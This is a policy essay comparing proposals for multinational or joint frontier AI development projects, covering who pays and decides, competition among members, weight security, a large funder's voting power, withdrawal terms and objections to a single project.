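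*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies, and Western AI and chip companies. Its model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which an ally's access depends partly on how much it pays. The partners would first agree to buy the next generation of AI chips and use them to train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build larger clusters, and chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or eventually only to the partnership. Private labs could still legally train frontier models but wouldn't have the chips to do so. They could join the partnership, train smaller models or build on the partnership's model. Users in member countries would use the joint model remotely, or licensed companies and agencies would receive the weights and accept monitoring.

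### A partnership of smaller powers and a company open to investors

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published in Oxford, sets out a plan for countries other than the United States and China to develop advanced AI together. It estimates that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster of chips behind it $20.6 billion, which almost none of these countries could keep paying alone. The countries would pool computing power, expert-labelled data and researchers at a few core sites. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it, and whether members get equal rights or rights scaled to their contributions.

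It's doubtful that such a partnership could reach the frontier. The memo's plan relies on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Half a million chips would be less than a third of that number, although newer chips count for more than one H100 each. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership could bet on research approaches that need less scale, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. That figure includes emigrants who may not want to leave American labs.

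*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that existing company law is faster to use than a new treaty organisation and probably harder to overturn. But shareholders would share the profits and votes, not the research, and if there were several companies, the plan would not require them to show each other their methods.

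| Plan | Who pays | Who decides | Who can use the model | Frontier projects outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Coalition | Nvidia supplies the computing power | Presumably Nvidia | Everyone, after release | Continue |
| Forethought's project | Governments and investors | Countries, by share of investment | Members, and others in good standing, by remote access | Members need permission; others lose AI trade |
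| Brundage's "CERN for AI" | Companies and governments, in growing steps | Undecided, with wider approval for risky steps | Many users, some with weaker versions | Legal at first, perhaps not later |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | Users and licensed operators in member countries | Lose access to the newest chips |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Member countries | Managers under members' oversight; votes undecided | Probably licensed firms in member countries | Continue |
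| Bostrom's company or companies | Shareholders | Shareholders, within government rules | Customers | Continue, unless governments favour one company |

### Where members would still compete

The Nemotron Coalition barely limits competition. Members sell rival products built on the shared model or on their own models, and the coalition competes with closed labs. Abecassis and colleagues want much the same arrangement, in which private firms tune a common base model for hospitals, banks or other customers.

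Under the allied partnership, companies would eventually compete only on applications and smaller models. Under Forethought's plan, members would agree not to train a model with more than $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations unless the project approved and could check that the model wouldn't be able to automate much AI research. Developers could still compete for the project's contract, but a company that lost might have no frontier work until the next contract. Under Brundage's plan, teams would keep working on different systems until the third step, when the collaboration would pick which systems to scale up.

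Forethought's terms allow more than one contractor, so a joint project could keep some competition among its contractors, as CERN does between its ATLAS and CMS experiments. The project would then have to divide its computing power and accept a higher risk of leaks.

None of these arrangements sets a rule for paying members for their ideas. Forethought's project would own everything its contractors developed and distribute profits according to investment, so a company that supplied a crucial method would earn only what its contract gave it. Brundage calls commercialisation a key question but leaves it for his readers to answer. Abecassis and colleagues go a little further and want an agreement that protects what members bring and shares what they develop together, including trade secrets, because frontier labs rely on secrecy much more than on patents. But firm A in the three-firm example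 still couldn't tell from any of these plans what it would earn once firm B's method had replaced its own.

### What openness costs in security

Once Nvidia publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can adapt the model, including people who want to remove its safeguards. BNN Bloomberg links growing attention to open models with a series of hacks by AI agents, since open models have no enforceable limits on such use. But Briski argues that countries and companies need open models to strengthen their security. Both could be right, because defenders and attackers would get the same tool. The risk an open consortium creates depends mainly on how much more capable its model is than what attackers already have.

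Brundage would keep the most capable weights secret and be open about nearly everything else, including who can change the model's behaviour and what went wrong in any security incident. He also suggests dividing secret methods among separate groups, so that one defector couldn't take them all. Dividing them would make it harder for members to learn from one another. In the three-firm example, a rule keeping B's researchers out of A's area would have stopped B from improving on A's method. Brundage recognises that such divisions may be impractical and wants to test them on a small scale.

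The allied partnership would keep its computers in the United States, and US national security agencies would handle its security. Staff might need citizenship and intrusive background checks, and they might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that such rules would hurt recruitment and slow research, and warns that secrecy can prevent people from questioning bad assumptions.

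Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect a stored copy well, but a model in use is harder to protect because the chips that run it need the weights in a usable form, and half of those chips would be in the United States.

### Whether a large funder could take over

Forethought's voting rules look stricter than they are. Suppose companies buy the whole 23% of shares on offer. Those shares carry no votes, so if they drop out of the count, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points:

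$$\frac{52}{100-23} \approx 67.5\%.$$

That is just over two-thirds, so the only remaining restraint on major decisions would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If that is an oversight, the smaller founders would need to correct it before signing.

All the founders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, as protection in case the United States tried to seize the project. Bostrom suggests a more cautious version for his company, in which no foreign country could stop the computers alone but any two-thirds of a chosen group could.

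Shareholding has a similar weakness. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn the same profit, but they carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on their class. If a company had 989 one-vote shares, 10 ten-vote shares and one 1,000-vote share, the owner of the 1,000-vote share would receive 0.1% of the profit and cast 48% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, and suggests a limit of perhaps 20% on any one country's holding. He also estimates that worldwide share ownership, though unequal, is less concentrated than control of a purely American project would be. His comparison assumes that money and influence go together, but the share classes would separate them.

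The allied partnership would let the US government make the decisions, partly because votes could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies could object and withdraw if the US government ignored them. The smaller powers' partnership has no single dominant funder, but it would depend on chips from American companies, so the United States could restrict it without being a member.

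A large member could also hold the project back. Brundage worries that a country with a secret AI programme might use its votes to slow the joint one. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in either programme.

### What a member could take with it

Leaving the Nemotron Coalition is easy because members never had anything exclusive. A company that left couldn't take back its data, but it could keep using every model already published, just as a member of Tapestry could keep its own version. It would also have as much access as before to the models that Nvidia published later.

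Allies in the US-led partnership would have the formal right to withdraw at any time. They would have the most bargaining power at the beginning, when the project needed Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Once the partnership had a large cluster in the United States and first claim on new chips, a country that left would lose access to both. A company that left would be in a similar position, and after a few years without training its own frontier model, it might also have lost the staff needed to train one.

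Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It is written as an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A country that left would lose its right to buy the most advanced chips. If it then trained a large model without permission, the remaining members would cut it off from AI-related trade. The founders might want these terms, since a country that could leave with the weights could immediately start a rival project. But the same terms would make a cautious government reluctant to join.

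Brundage's small steps make it easy to leave early, because a company that has pledged 1% of its chips can withdraw them and carry on. It can't take back the methods it has taught its rivals, though, and its own researchers will remember what they learned. Members of the smaller powers' partnership would keep their own data centres and trained staff even if the project failed. Bostrom's shareholders could sell their shares for money but would get no technology.

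### The case against a single project

The most serious objection to a single project is that whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Forethought names this among its main hesitations, and Brundage says a badly designed project could make matters much worse. But he argues that many parties can share control of a project based in one place, as European governments do at CERN. Forethought adds that each country in a coalition would insist on checks because it feared domination by the others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that power is already concentrated in a handful of companies. That is true, but a customer or government that distrusts one of four developers can turn to another, and a single project would remove that choice.

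Critics also expect a joint project to be slow. The F-35 programme, the model for the allied partnership, became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Brundage acknowledges this risk. He would leave to private companies whatever they do better, and plan in advance how to close the project if it became ineffective. Building in stages would also help, since the partners could judge each cluster before paying for the next.

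A single project would probably also try fewer ideas. Brundage observes that one company's results often surprise the others, and concludes that they have different insights and would gain from combining them. But they might not have found such different things if they had all worked to one plan, which is a reason to keep them apart. In Boudreau and Lakhani's contest, the group that shared everything tried fewer approaches but produced the best program. A joint project might likewise gain at first and later run short of new ideas.

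Bostrom objects that a joint project would not by itself stop the race. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up its own satellite network. Governments would also have to ban or block other frontier projects, and if they could agree on that, they might just as well do it for a company with shareholders in many countries. He grants that China might close its own projects more readily for an organisation it helped to run than for an American firm. Forethought would offer outsiders shares, trade and security promises in return for holding back, but a country that expected AGI to determine the balance of power might not consider that enough.

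The larger training runs in Forethought's plan would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this in exchange for a developer that can slow down or stop at the critical moment. The exchange is bad if the project has the legal power to stop but its members can't agree to use it, or if an outside rival is closer than they thought. Under the voting rules, the United States alone or any four founders together could block any major decision.

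*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks an allied project as less feasible than a national or private one. Brundage's first two steps seem more feasible, because companies could build secure data centres and test one another's models without giving up their own research. They could then see how well they worked together before deciding whether to pool anything more valuable.
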